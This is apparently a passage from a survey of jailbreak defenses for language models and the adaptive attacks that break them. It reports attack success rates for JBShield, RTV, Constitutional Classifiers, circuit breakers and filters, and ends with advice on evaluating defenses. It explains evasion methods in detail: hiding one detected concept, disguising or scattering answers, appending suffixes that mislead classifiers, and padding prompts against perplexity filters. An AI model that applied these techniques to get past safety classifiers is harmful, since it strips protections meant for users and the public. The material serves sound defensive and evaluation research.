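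The original JBShield evaluation reported an ASR of 0% in some settings, including against versions of GCG modified to evade it. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, tested it on Llama-3-8B with a different modification of GCG. The ASR averaged 46.2% across five settings, with a high of 53.4%. With the steering component, the ASR still reached 30.7%. The defense failed because it flags a prompt only when it detects both concepts, so an attacker can evade it by hiding one.

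These percentages exclude requests for which the search didn't produce a candidate suffix. In the strongest setting, the search produced one for 88 of 100 requests, so the attack succeeded on 47 of the 100, or 27 with steering. Recalibrating JBShield on a different number of examples didn't remove the weakness, and the ASR against one recalibrated version was 64%.

#### The rebuilt defense

Derya and Sunar's replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), has no such pair of conditions. It measures the cosine similarity between the prompt's activations and the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens. This gives a list of 15 numbers, $f(x)$, which they call a fingerprint. RTV then measures how unusual the fingerprint is compared with those of ordinary harmless prompts, which have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

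$$d(x) = \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu)}$$

RTV measures how far a prompt's fingerprint is from those of ordinary prompts using the Mahalanobis distance, which is larger when the fingerprint deviates in ways that ordinary prompts' fingerprints rarely do. It computes the same distance from plain harmful requests and flags a prompt if both distances are large. Calibrating RTV requires no jailbreak examples.

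At a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, RTV detected all 164 prompts from the attack that had broken JBShield. At 1%, it detected 81%. Its results on standard attacks were more uneven:

| Attack | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98% | 88% |
| AutoDAN | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR | 77% | 58% |
| DrAttack | 97% | 100% |
| Requests encoded in Base64 | 97% | 100% |
| Requests in Zulu | 99% | 100% |
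| GCG modified against JBShield | About 0% | 100% |

JBShield has an advantage in this comparison because it uses 30 examples of each attack and assumes that the defender knows which attack to expect. Among the standard attacks, PAIR was the hardest for both defenses. Derya and Sunar attribute this to PAIR's prompts producing activations close to those of harmless prompts. Consistent with this, Chua and colleagues found that PAIR lowers the harmfulness signal. But they also found that PAIR leaves the refusal signal active, so the activations of some PAIR prompts might instead resemble those of plain harmful requests, which RTV also lets through.

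When Derya and Sunar designed attacks against RTV itself, the best one had an ASR of 7% and needed 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. That figure may be too low. Their search objective contains a term meant to bring the fingerprint closer to those of harmless prompts, but minimizing the published formula would push it further away. The formula may be a misprint, but if the experiments used it as written, this term weakened the attack. In a pilot, the smallest of the five weights they tried for the term worked best, which is consistent with that explanation. Until someone repeats the test, the 7% is weak evidence that RTV resists an informed attacker.

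### Does reading the answer close the gap?

An answer classifier judges what the model wrote, so it doesn't need to recognize the attack. If GCG and PAIR both lead to the same set of instructions, the classifier should catch both or miss both. This holds only if the harmful content is recognizable in the answer. An attacker can get the model to disguise the answer, spread it over several innocent-looking replies, or include text that misleads the classifier.

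Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* under conditions that should favor the defender. They tried only to stop a model from giving instructions for building a bomb. Human judges counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained enough specific detail to build a lethal device.

#### Refusal training on fixed jailbreaks

Before turning to classifiers, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to refuse 3,725 fixed attack prompts from HarmBench, covering many subjects. They made three versions, each with a different proportion of attacks in the training data. Against the original model, PAIR produced 338 answers that their classifier flagged. Against the three trained models combined, it produced one, which was a false positive.

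Other attacks still worked. A suffix found by random search, which had succeeded every time on the original model, succeeded 97%, 51% and 0% of the time on the three trained versions. A handwritten prompt that framed the subject as a policy question succeeded 10%, 50% and 60% of the time. These last three rates come from only ten answers each, so the apparent rise may be due to chance, but all three models were clearly still vulnerable.

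Training on fixed prompts stopped PAIR but not every semantic attack, and two of the three models remained vulnerable to a token-level attack. Wang and colleagues say the training worked against PAIR because PAIR's prompts resemble the fixed jailbreaks in the training data. An evaluation that included only PAIR would have missed both other weaknesses.

#### Classifiers that read answers or transcripts

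Wang and colleagues then put classifiers around the models. Some read only the answer, while transcript classifiers read the prompt and answer together. The researchers reported the share of ordinary requests a classifier would have to refuse to catch every successful jailbreak they found, rather than an attack success rate. They considered a defense broken if this share was above 5%.

| Classifier | What it reads | Fixed jailbreaks | PAIR | Policy question | Prompt injection | Searched suffix |
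|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, Mistral | Answer | 0% | 0.4% | 96% | 31% | 100% |
| HarmBench, Llama | Answer | 0% | 0.3% | 6% | 65% | 31% |
| HarmBench, GPT-4o | Answer | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 100% | – |
| Llama Guard 2 | Transcript | 0% | 6% | 18–22% | 37–38% | 23–38% |
| Wang and colleagues' classifier | Transcript | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The PAIR results support the argument best, since all three answer classifiers stopped the attack with almost no downside. Llama Guard 2, which also reads the prompt, did worse, possibly because PAIR's framing could influence it directly. However, the test counted a PAIR attempt as a success only if Wang and colleagues' own classifier labeled the exchange harmful, so it would have missed a harmful answer that both this classifier and the defending one labeled harmless.

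The policy question is harder to explain with this argument, because its answers were openly harmful and two of the three answer classifiers still failed. The third, built on GPT-4o, a much more capable model, succeeded. So reading the harmful content isn't enough if the classifier can't recognize it as harmful.

The last two columns cover attacks in which the attacker controls part of the answer. In the prompt injection, the attacker got the model to format its answer to mislead the classifier. In the searched suffix attack, the attacker got the model to append a string that made the classifier label the answer harmless. All the existing classifiers tested against these attacks failed, and the one built on GPT-4o failed completely against the injection. Wang and colleagues conclude that its greater capability also created a new weakness.

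Their own transcript classifier uses GPT-4o to work through a checklist, and blocks the answer if any item is positive or the response departs from the expected format. They improved it after six of more than 3,000 human attempts succeeded. The final version withstood PAIR and the attacks in the last three columns, but one of 321 fixed jailbreaks (0.3%) broke it consistently. This appears as 100% in the table because the classifier has no adjustable threshold, so the only setting that would block that jailbreak is refusing everything.

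#### Results by attack in a classifier pipeline

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the research group FAR.AI, used classifiers to check both the prompts sent to Qwen3-14B and its answers. The best classifier was a version of Gemma 2 given instructions and a few labeled examples but no special training. The study tested it against PAP, Best-of-N, and ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and places it inside a template.

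On ClearHarm, a set of requests with no plausible harmless purpose, the pipeline reduced the ASR to 0%. On StrongREJECT, which covers a broader range of harmful requests, some attacks still succeeded, and PAP succeeded far more often than the other two. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that PAP exploits requests that could have legitimate uses, so the prompt looks benign and the answer reads like a responsible discussion even though it contains harmful information. If so, an answer classifier's performance can still depend on the attack type, because persuasion changes the tone of the answer as well as the prompt.

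The conditions favored the defender. McKenzie and colleagues set the thresholds so that each pipeline refused 15% of harmless requests, far too many for most products. These attacks also weren't designed for the pipeline, and a later attack that targeted its components in stages succeeded on 71% of the ClearHarm requests.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has published the most extensive human tests of classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, combine a prompt classifier with an answer classifier. They have language models generate training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. They then translate and paraphrase the examples and apply known jailbreak techniques to them.

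The answer classifier has to work while the model is still writing, since a user sees the text as it appears. For an answer with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$ and a label $y$ for whether the complete answer is harmful, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathrm{BCE}\left(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\right)$$

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a standard loss for yes-or-no predictions, and the other term keeps the classifier close to an ordinary language model. Together, they train the classifier to predict from each partial answer whether the full answer will be harmful, so it can stop the model before it completes the harmful part. The prompt classifier is also meant to block attempts to set up a code that would make the answer unreadable without the prompt.

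Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version, with rewards of up to $15,000. The goal was to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most requests in a subject area. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, though participants did obtain some harmful information. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed, but it relied on a bug that released up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

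The early version refused too many harmless requests for practical use, so Sharma and colleagues trained another. The new version blocked more than 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, compared with 14% refused by the model alone. It increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of attacks tested only the early version, so the results don't show that one system had both the robustness and the low refusal rate.

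#### Disguised answers and the 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports two ways around this design. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters the request through harmless-looking text and has the model reassemble it. In an obfuscation attack, the model writes its answer in substitute terms or metaphors, and an answer classifier that doesn't receive the prompt can't identify what they refer to. Both attacks can succeed without producing an answer that is recognizably harmful on its own.

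Disguising an answer can make it less accurate. Two attacks that combined these techniques lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32% and 49%, respectively. The second attack reduced accuracy much less than the first, so a better disguise might reduce it even less.

The solution was to replace the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the prompt. Later versions use less compute by running a lightweight check on all traffic and a more demanding one only on suspicious exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues had people try to get each system to answer eight questions about the same kinds of weapons. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

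| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage system with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Four of the vulnerabilities in the older design and one in the exchange classifier worked on all eight questions. Participants found no such attack on either two-stage system, although experts outside the program broke the one without a probe, using considerable effort and automated tools. An estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system revealed one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The system flagged one in 2,000 real requests, but its false-alarm rate could be lower because some of those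 requests may have been harmful.

The ranking of the four systems is less certain than it appears in the table. If the oldest and newest designs were equally vulnerable and attempts were independent, a difference at least as large as the observed one would favor the newest design by chance about 15% of the time. The systems also protected different models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and rewards partway through. The evidence that reading the prompt and answer together helps is therefore only suggestive, though there is a clear reason to expect that it would.

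#### Reading activations during the answer

The final system first checks the protected model's activations with a linear probe. Unlike Latent Guard, the probe keeps running while the model generates its answer. It computes a score $z_t = W^\top\psi_t + b$, where $\psi_t$ contains the activations from all layers at token $t$, and averages the score over neighboring tokens so that one odd token can't trigger a refusal. When the average is high enough, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the classifier's score with the probe's.

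On about 7,000 saved exchanges from human attackers, the probe did almost as well as a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, and combining the two did better than either alone. The probe's scores correlated less with that classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. This suggests the model's activations contain useful information that a separate classifier doesn't get from the text.

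Reading activations while the model answers may also help. Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal signals return once a model begins to answer a DAN or PAIR prompt, and a probe could use them to detect both attacks. The signals recovered much less for CodeAttack, so disguised answers may be hard for probes to detect too.

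## What happens when the attacker adapts to the defense

Many of the low GCG scores in published comparisons come from saved prompts or from a short run of an unmodified search. Such a score reflects the test as well as the defense, and it can have three causes:

- The model is robust, so working suffixes don't exist or are too rare for any realistic search to find.
- The optimizer failed. Working suffixes exist, but the search didn't reach one.
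- The researcher found the suffix on a different, undefended model, and it doesn't transfer.

Only a robust model will hold up against an attacker who keeps trying. If GCG fails mostly because its searches are weak and its suffixes transfer poorly, better testing should shrink the gap between token-level and semantic attacks.

Poor transfer is the easiest cause to recognize. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) trains a language model to write GCG-like suffixes in bulk. Suffixes tuned to undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded on none of 100 test requests in one set and 10 of 520 in another after the model received circuit breakers, the training method that disrupts harmful activations. These figures are weak evidence of how well suffixes would work if an attacker found them on the defended model itself.

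### The Purple Problem

In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) tested whether defenses could stop a model from ever writing the word "purple", a rule that can be checked without a judge. They had ChatGPT generate 3,552 questions whose answers would likely include the word, such as what color red and blue make. Then they trained three seven-billion-parameter models to prefer answers without "purple". On 285 test questions, the original models used the word 85% to 89% of the time, and the trained models never did.

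GCG suffixes optimized against the trained models made them output the forbidden word again on at least 96% of the questions. Kim and colleagues then adversarially trained the models on such suffixes, and the new models resisted every suffix in a fresh set from the same source. The defense would therefore have scored perfectly on a static evaluation. But when they ran GCG again on the adversarially trained models, the word appeared on 91% of questions for Llama-IT, a version of Llama tuned to follow instructions, and on 100% for Vicuna.

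The new suffixes usually took more work to find. The table gives the suffix length and number of steps that Kim and colleagues used.

| Model | Undefended | Trained to avoid the word | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 20 tokens, 100 steps | 100 tokens, 500 steps | 300 tokens, 2,300 steps |
| Vicuna | 20 tokens, 50 steps | 100 tokens, 1,000 steps | 100 tokens, 500 steps |
| Llama-2-chat | 50 tokens, 100 steps | 200 tokens, 1,500 steps | 300 tokens, 1,000 steps, without the chat template |

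Adversarially trained Llama-IT would probably have looked robust under GCG's original settings of 20 tokens and 500 steps, though a shorter search than the one that worked reliably might sometimes have succeeded too. Vicuna didn't even require a longer search after adversarial training, since the second search took half as many steps as the first.

Only Llama-2-chat's result remains ambiguous. With its usual chat template, 3,000 search steps produced only odd capitalizations such as "PUrPLe", which the rule doesn't count. The attack succeeded only after Kim and colleagues removed the template, which ordinary chatbot users can't do, and it then worked on 92% of questions. The model may be robust in normal use, or a better search might have broken it.

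The Purple Problem is easier for GCG than a real jailbreak. GCG searches for text that makes the answer begin with "Purple", and any answer that does counts as a success. In a real jailbreak, the model can begin by agreeing and still write nothing harmful.

### Getting past filters and paraphrasers

Kim and colleagues also attacked defenses that act on the prompt. A paraphraser and a perplexity filter each stopped every ordinary suffix on Llama-IT. To beat the paraphraser, they added an instruction to copy the suffix unchanged, and the model produced the word on 90% of questions. To beat the filter, they put ordinary text before the question to lower the average perplexity, and the model produced the word every time.

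Padding helps much less against a windowed filter. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, built such a filter from counts of how often one token follows another in a trillion tokens of text. The filter scores each window of eight tokens and blocks almost all of the usual GCG prompts. They then changed GCG to consider only replacement tokens that pass the filter.

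Averaged over ten models, GCG adapted to the perplexity filter succeeded on 24% of requests, compared with 28% for ordinary GCG without a filter. PAIR succeeded on 13% with or without the filter. The filter had produced the most consistent gap in the static comparisons, but it reduced GCG's success rate by only four percentage points once GCG adapted, and GCG still succeeded more often than PAIR. The success rate of PRS, which combines a handwritten template with a suffix found by random search, fell from 89% to 82% with the filter.

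The filter in this experiment was lenient, since Boreiko and colleagues set its threshold to pass 99.9% of ordinary text. A stricter filter would restrict the attacker more but also block more harmless prompts. PAIR's low score also depends on the setup, which included a safety-oriented system prompt. Still, the experiment shows that a filter can stop almost every existing GCG prompt and leave plenty of others for a modified search to find. Jain and colleagues had little success in earlier attempts to adapt token-level attacks to perplexity filters, which Boreiko and colleagues attribute to weak attacks.

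### Why a search can fail on a vulnerable model

A defense can make GCG's gradients uninformative, for example by making the loss change so abruptly between neighboring prompts that a linear estimate is useless. The search then tests poor candidates and stalls, although prompts that would jailbreak the model still exist.

Researchers working on image classifiers met this problem years earlier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine published defenses and found that seven relied on obscuring gradients. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) similarly argues that GCG fails against SecAlign, which trains models to ignore injected instructions, because the gradients give the search little useful guidance.

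Vision researchers check an attack by letting it change an image without limit. The attack should then always succeed, because the attacker could replace the image with another one. If it fails, the defense has probably defeated the optimizer. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) points out that this check doesn't carry over directly to language models. Automated attacks on them often fail without considerable manual effort, even when the prompt is unlimited and the model is undefended, so a failed attack is much harder to interpret.

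*Gradient Cuff* (2024) introduces a detector that estimates how sharply the model's refusal loss changes around a prompt and flags prompts where the change is steep. Its developers tested it against an adapted GCG that looked for suffixes that work on both the prompt and slightly altered copies of it, which should flatten the loss. The search did flatten the loss, but not enough to get below the detection threshold. They note that this version of GCG is much harder to optimize than the original, so the attack's failure could be due to the detector or to the search.

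#### A better target for the search

A search can also fail because it optimizes for the wrong target. In one example on Gemma 7B, GCG raised the probability of the agreeable opening it was targeting above 60%, but the model still finished its answer harmlessly. GCG might have been able to elicit other harmful answers with different openings.

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, replace the fixed opening with the expected harmfulness of the model's answers. At each step, the attack collects up to four answers $y_i$, and a judge gives each a reward $R(y_i)$ between 0 and 1. The search then minimizes

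$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(R(y_i) - \bar R_{-i}\right)\log P(y_i \mid x)$$

where $\bar R_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other answers. If one of four answers is fully harmful and the rest are harmless, the harmful one gets a weight of 1 and each of the others gets −1/3. The search makes the harmful answer more probable and the others less so. When the model produces a new harmful answer, the attack can pursue that one instead.

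With the rest of GCG unchanged, the new objective raised the success rate on 200 HarmBench requests from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B and from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B. Part of the increase might come from overfitting to the judge, because the same judge guided the search and scored the results. Geisler and colleagues also tried the objective in another gradient attack, with a different judge guiding the search. The gains were smaller on the Llama models (57% to 69%, and 17% to 22%) but still large on Gemma 7B (54% to 84%), so overfitting to the judge can't explain all of the improvement.

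They also replaced GCG's gradient-guided swaps with random ones and used the new objective only to choose among them. This version beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin on Llama 3. At least on this model, a poor objective held GCG back more than poor gradients did.

The later *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) chooses a new target answer in each round from the model's own answers. With the same budget, it succeeded on 100% of requests in two benchmarks, while the REINFORCE attack averaged 52.5% on one and 48.3% on the other.

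*Claudini* (2026) uses AI agents to design the optimizer. The agents received more than 30 published attack algorithms and a fixed computing budget, then repeatedly wrote and tested new ones. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, the best existing method succeeded on 48% of 40 held-out requests and the best new one on 80%. On Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 82% to 100%, even though the agents had developed the algorithm on unrelated models. Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning known techniques. The defended models hadn't changed, so the lower scores partly reflected how well people had tuned their attacks.

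### Circuit breakers under stronger attacks

Circuit breakers are a good test case because several teams have attacked them in different ways. The original evaluation, in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), was broader than most and included GCG, PAIR, handwritten jailbreaks and attacks on the model's internals.

One attack on Llama-3-8B defended with circuit breakers shifts the prompt's embeddings, as continuous adversarial training (CAT) does, but with no limit on the size of the shift. It had succeeded on only 9.6% of requests, which was suspicious because an attacker with that much freedom should nearly always succeed. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) made three changes to the attack, without tuning any of them. Using a different optimizer and starting the search from a meaningful instruction instead of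 a row of x's raised the success rate to 52%. Collecting 20 answers over the course of each attack, and counting a success if any was harmful, raised it to 100%.

The attack requires the model's parameters, so the result is mainly relevant to open models. Schwinn and Geisler themselves call the attack unrealistically strong for proprietary ones. The result shows that circuit breakers leave harmful answers reachable, but a text prompt might not reach them.

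Geisler and colleagues' attack uses ordinary tokens. Against circuit breakers, GCG succeeded on 2% of requests with the usual objective and 23% with the new one. In their abstract, they report an increase from 2% to 50%, but the 50% comes from a subset of requests on which attacks had already broken the undefended model. For this subset, they also started the search from a harmful answer the undefended model had given.

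Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% attack success rate on HarmBench with prompts written by a trained attacker model. The results below use different sets of requests and some different models, but together they show how much a single defense's score depends on the attack.

| Attack on circuit breakers | Tested by | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Suffixes written for the undefended model | *AmpleGCG-Plus* | 2% |
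| GCG with the usual objective | Geisler and colleagues | 2% |
| GCG with the REINFORCE objective | Geisler and colleagues | 23% |
| Embedding attack with a better optimizer and starting point | Schwinn and Geisler | 52% |
| The same attack, counting any of 20 answers | Schwinn and Geisler | 100% |
| Attacker model trained by reinforcement learning | Nasr and colleagues | 100% |

### Attackers that learn

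Nasr and colleagues' attacker is a language model without safety training, and they give it the methods section of the paper describing the defense. In each session, it writes a prompt, receives the defended model's answer and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. PAIR works similarly, but its attacker keeps no information from earlier runs. Nasr and colleagues use reinforcement learning to update their attacker's parameters across 32 sessions per request, so it gets better at breaking that specific defense.

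One study tested two jailbreak defenses, circuit breakers and RPO. RPO uses gradients to find text that the developer adds to the prompt to make the model refuse known attacks. Against RPO, a trained attacker succeeded on 98% of HarmBench requests, and a gradient attack that followed the original GCG implementation succeeded on 96%. A standard search against the defended model was therefore enough to break RPO. The study tested circuit breakers only against the trained attacker.

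The trained attacker combines features of GCG and PAIR. Its score for these two defenses adds a harm classifier's verdict to the probability the model assigns to a target harmful text, which is close to what GCG optimizes. Unlike PAIR, the attacker therefore needs the model's token probabilities, but its prompts read like PAIR's. One that broke RPO framed a request for dangerous information as material for a spy thriller. Such prompts result from heavy optimization but have none of the improbable text or fragile suffixes that many defenses against GCG depend on.

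The other ten defenses in the study target prompt injection, and adaptive attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time. Human testers and an automated search both attempted 29 prompt-injection scenarios. The humans together succeeded in all of them, and the search succeeded in 69%. That comparison favors the humans, because it pools the efforts of many participants but gives the search only one run per scenario. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

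Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against circuit breakers, so neither defense reliably stops a well-informed attacker with a large budget. The difference doesn't show that RPO is stronger. Nasr and colleagues warn that their success rates are not necessarily comparable across defenses, because they kept each defense's original benchmark and chose the attack they expected to work best.

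### Combining GCG and PAIR

A simpler way to combine the two kinds of attack is to add a GCG suffix to a PAIR prompt. Ahmed, Kandula and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies*, have an attacker model write a new prompt each round and add a suffix optimized for the conversation so far. To save time, they optimize only one token of the suffix.

The table gives success rates in percent. The first two result columns are for undefended models, with Llama Guard's score before the slash and a stricter Mistral-based judge's score after it. The last two columns are for the combined attack against each detector.

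| Target | PAIR | GCG and PAIR | Against JBShield | Against Gradient Cuff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 44 / 76 | 78 / 87 | 37 | 58 |
| Llama-2-7B | 9 / 31 | 24 / 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23 / 58 | 79 / 92 | 0 | 0 |

The combination did better than PAIR in every case except on Llama-2 under the Mistral judge. How much the suffix contributed is unclear, because the PAIR figures come from prompts generated in advance, while the combined attack could respond to the target's refusals. Running PAIR live with the same number of rounds would have separated the benefit of the suffix from the benefit of feedback.

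On Vicuna, PAIR alone almost never got past Gradient Cuff or JBShield, but the combined attack often did. Gradient Cuff's resistance to its developers' own adapted GCG therefore didn't show that it was robust in general, at least on this model. Both detectors blocked every attack on Llama-2 and Llama-3, but Ahmed and colleagues hadn't designed the attack around either detector. Derya and Sunar note that attackers have bypassed other defenses that read activations by also optimizing for activations that look harmless, so an attack optimized against JBShield may get past it on the Llama models as well.

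### Defenses that only raise the cost

A defense that fails against a difficult attack may still stop easier ones, and most people who try a jailbreak don't train an attacker model first. Nasr and colleagues call detectors limited but still useful because they block some unsophisticated attacks.

In their prompt-injection tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a detector called PIGuard cut the success rate of a fixed attack template from 30% to zero and that of the adaptive search from 100% to 71%. It also raised the median number of queries needed for a success from 13 to 46. But with PIGuard, the system completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Another detector, PromptGuard, hardly affected ordinary tasks, but the fixed template still succeeded 26% of the time and the adaptive search 94%.

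Making attacks harder to find helps less when attackers can reuse them. Kim and colleagues optimized each suffix on ten questions, and it then worked on most of the 285 test questions. Each search took an average of about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor. If someone publishes the suffix, others can use it without running their own search until the developer blocks it. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense shouldn't count as secure if an attacker can beat it with a day of computing on ordinary hardware.

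*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, describes the protection from current methods as bounded rather than absolute, and notes that measured robustness depends on the attacker's budget. A near-zero GCG score can therefore accurately reflect the risk from people who copy old suffixes but badly understate the risk from someone who runs a new search. Against circuit breakers, copied suffixes worked on about 2% of requests, while an attacker who could train against the defense succeeded on all of them.

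## Choosing attacks and reporting results in a defense paper

Many defense papers test only the kind of attack their authors had in mind, so a low ASR mostly confirms that the method does what they intended. A fairer test doesn't need every published attack. It needs attacks that differ in ways that matter to the defense, and a team can choose them as follows:

1. Write down what must be true of an attack for the defense to stop it.
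2. Choose an attack for which this is false, and record the expected result before running it.
3. Add a strong attack of each other kind: with and without a search, in garbled and in fluent text, and spread over several turns.
4. Confirm that each attack works on the undefended model, then run it against the whole defended system.
5. Adapt at least one attack to the defense.

The first two steps follow the audit by Pratap and colleagues. They also recommend including a multi-turn attack, because single-prompt results didn't predict multi-turn results for any of their six models. DeepSeek-R1 refused all 100 single prompts, but 75.7% of four-turn conversations jailbroke it, even with a monitor running. The last step is the main demand of Nasr and colleagues.

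### The procedure applied to an imaginary defense

Suppose a team builds a defense called GistCheck. A small model reads each prompt and writes one sentence about what the user wants. A classifier blocks the prompt if that sentence describes something harmful. Otherwise, the target model receives the original prompt.

GistCheck relies on the summary of a harmful prompt mentioning the harm. The summary should mention it for GCG, which leaves the request in plain words and adds a suffix with nothing in it to summarize. This should fail for CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task, because an accurate summary might mention only that the user wants help completing a function. The team therefore picks CodeAttack for the second step and predicts that GistCheck will block few of its prompts.

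For the third step, the team adds GCG, PAIR, requests encoded in Base64, and the multi-turn attack ActorBreaker. They include GCG even though GistCheck should stop it, because such expectations can be wrong. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark of 100 harmful requests, tested Erase-and-Check on Vicuna. Erase-and-Check's guarantee covers short suffixes and not PAIR's rewritten prompts, yet the defense cut PAIR's success rate from 69% to zero and GCG's from 80% to 17%. Its safety filter probably flagged PAIR's prompts without needing any tokens erased.

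The fourth step, which is especially important for GCG, guards against crediting the defense when the attack was faulty. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B in several setups that a careful researcher might choose. Its ASR was 77% in one setup, 85% with a different chat template, 71% after rounding the model's parameters to eight bits, and 47% without a system message. On Llama-2, mishandling one invisible whitespace token lowered the ASR by 28%. They also found that widely used GCG code often lets through special tokens that no user could type, which makes the attack look stronger than it is.

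When GCG runs against the whole system, a suffix succeeds only if the summary passes the classifier and the target then gives a harmful answer. Reusing suffixes optimized against the target alone would be a transfer test, and JailbreakBench notes that such tests give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate.

PAIR is the easiest attack to adapt. The team can give its attacker model a description of GistCheck and, after each attempt, the target's answer, the summary and the classifier's score. The attacker model can then search for wordings whose summaries sound harmless. An outside attacker wouldn't normally have the summary, but could run a copy of GistCheck if the team publishes its code. The team should also spend some time attacking GistCheck by hand. Nasr and colleagues point out that a defense's designers are often best placed to find its weaknesses.

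### Why averages mislead

Adding a weak attack to the test set lowers the average attack success rate (ASR) but doesn't make the system any safer, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works best. In *MIXAT*, the seven ASRs for R2D2, the model trained on GCG suffixes, range from 0% for GCG to 65% for PAP, with an average of 21%. Adding another token-level attack that never succeeds would lower the average to 18%.

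*MIXAT* proposes a different summary, the at-least-one attack success rate (ALO-ASR). This is the share of requests for which at least one attack in the set succeeds. Let $s_{a,i}$ be 1 if attack $a$ succeeds on request $i$ and 0 otherwise. For $N$ requests,

$$\text{ALO-ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_a s_{a,i}$$

MixAT tested R2D2 on 40 requests. PAP succeeded on 26 of them, handwritten jailbreaks on 18 and TAP on six. PAIR, AutoDAN and plain requests succeeded on three each, and GCG on none. At least one attack succeeded on 31 requests, so the ALO-ASR is 77.5%.

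These counts alone would allow any value from 65% to 100%. The lower end would mean that the other attacks succeeded only where PAP did. The upper end is possible because the successes add up to 59, more than the number of requests. If each attack's successes were independent of the others', the expected value would be

$$1 - (0.35)(0.55)(0.85)(0.925)^3(1) \approx 0.87$$

or about 35 requests. The true count is four lower, so the attacks overlap more than independent ones would. Some requests are probably easier to get answered than others, whatever the attack. The evidence for this is modest. Given PAP's 26 successes, independent attacks would succeed on five or fewer of the other 14 requests about 4% of the time.

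Because the attacks succeed on many of the same requests, each additional attack tends to reveal fewer new vulnerable ones. PAP, TAP, PAIR and plain requests together succeeded on 28 requests, only two more than PAP alone. Handwritten jailbreaks succeeded on 18, at most three of them new. Still, a test with only PAP would have missed five vulnerable requests.

Readers can't calculate an ALO-ASR from published ASRs alone, because it depends on which requests each attack broke. If a paper publishes the outcome for every request, other researchers can add an attack and update the ALO-ASR.

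ALO-ASR can only rise or stay the same as a team adds attacks, so it is comparable only between defenses that faced the same attacks with the same budgets. It also doesn't show which attacks a defense is weak against. R2D2 and PAP-AT both have an ALO-ASR of 77.5%, but GCG never succeeded against R2D2 and succeeded 55% of the time against PAP-AT. ALO-ASR can also be noisy. When the MixAT team generated five attacks afresh against the same CAT model, the ALO-ASR was 70%, 40% and 55%. Teams should therefore repeat the attacks and report ALO-ASR beside the individual ASRs.

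### What zero successes in 40 can show

GCG's zero against R2D2 is compatible with a true success rate of nearly 9%. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no successes in 40 requests is $(1-p)^{40}$, which is still 2.5% when $p$ is 8.8%. The usual 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 0% to 8.8%. The Wilson interval, which Pratap and colleagues use because it behaves well near 0% and 100%, has the same upper limit here. For zero successes in $n$ requests, that limit simplifies to

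$$\frac{z^2}{n + z^2}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

With 100 requests the limit is 3.7%, and with 240 it is 1.6%. Getting it below 1% takes 381 requests.

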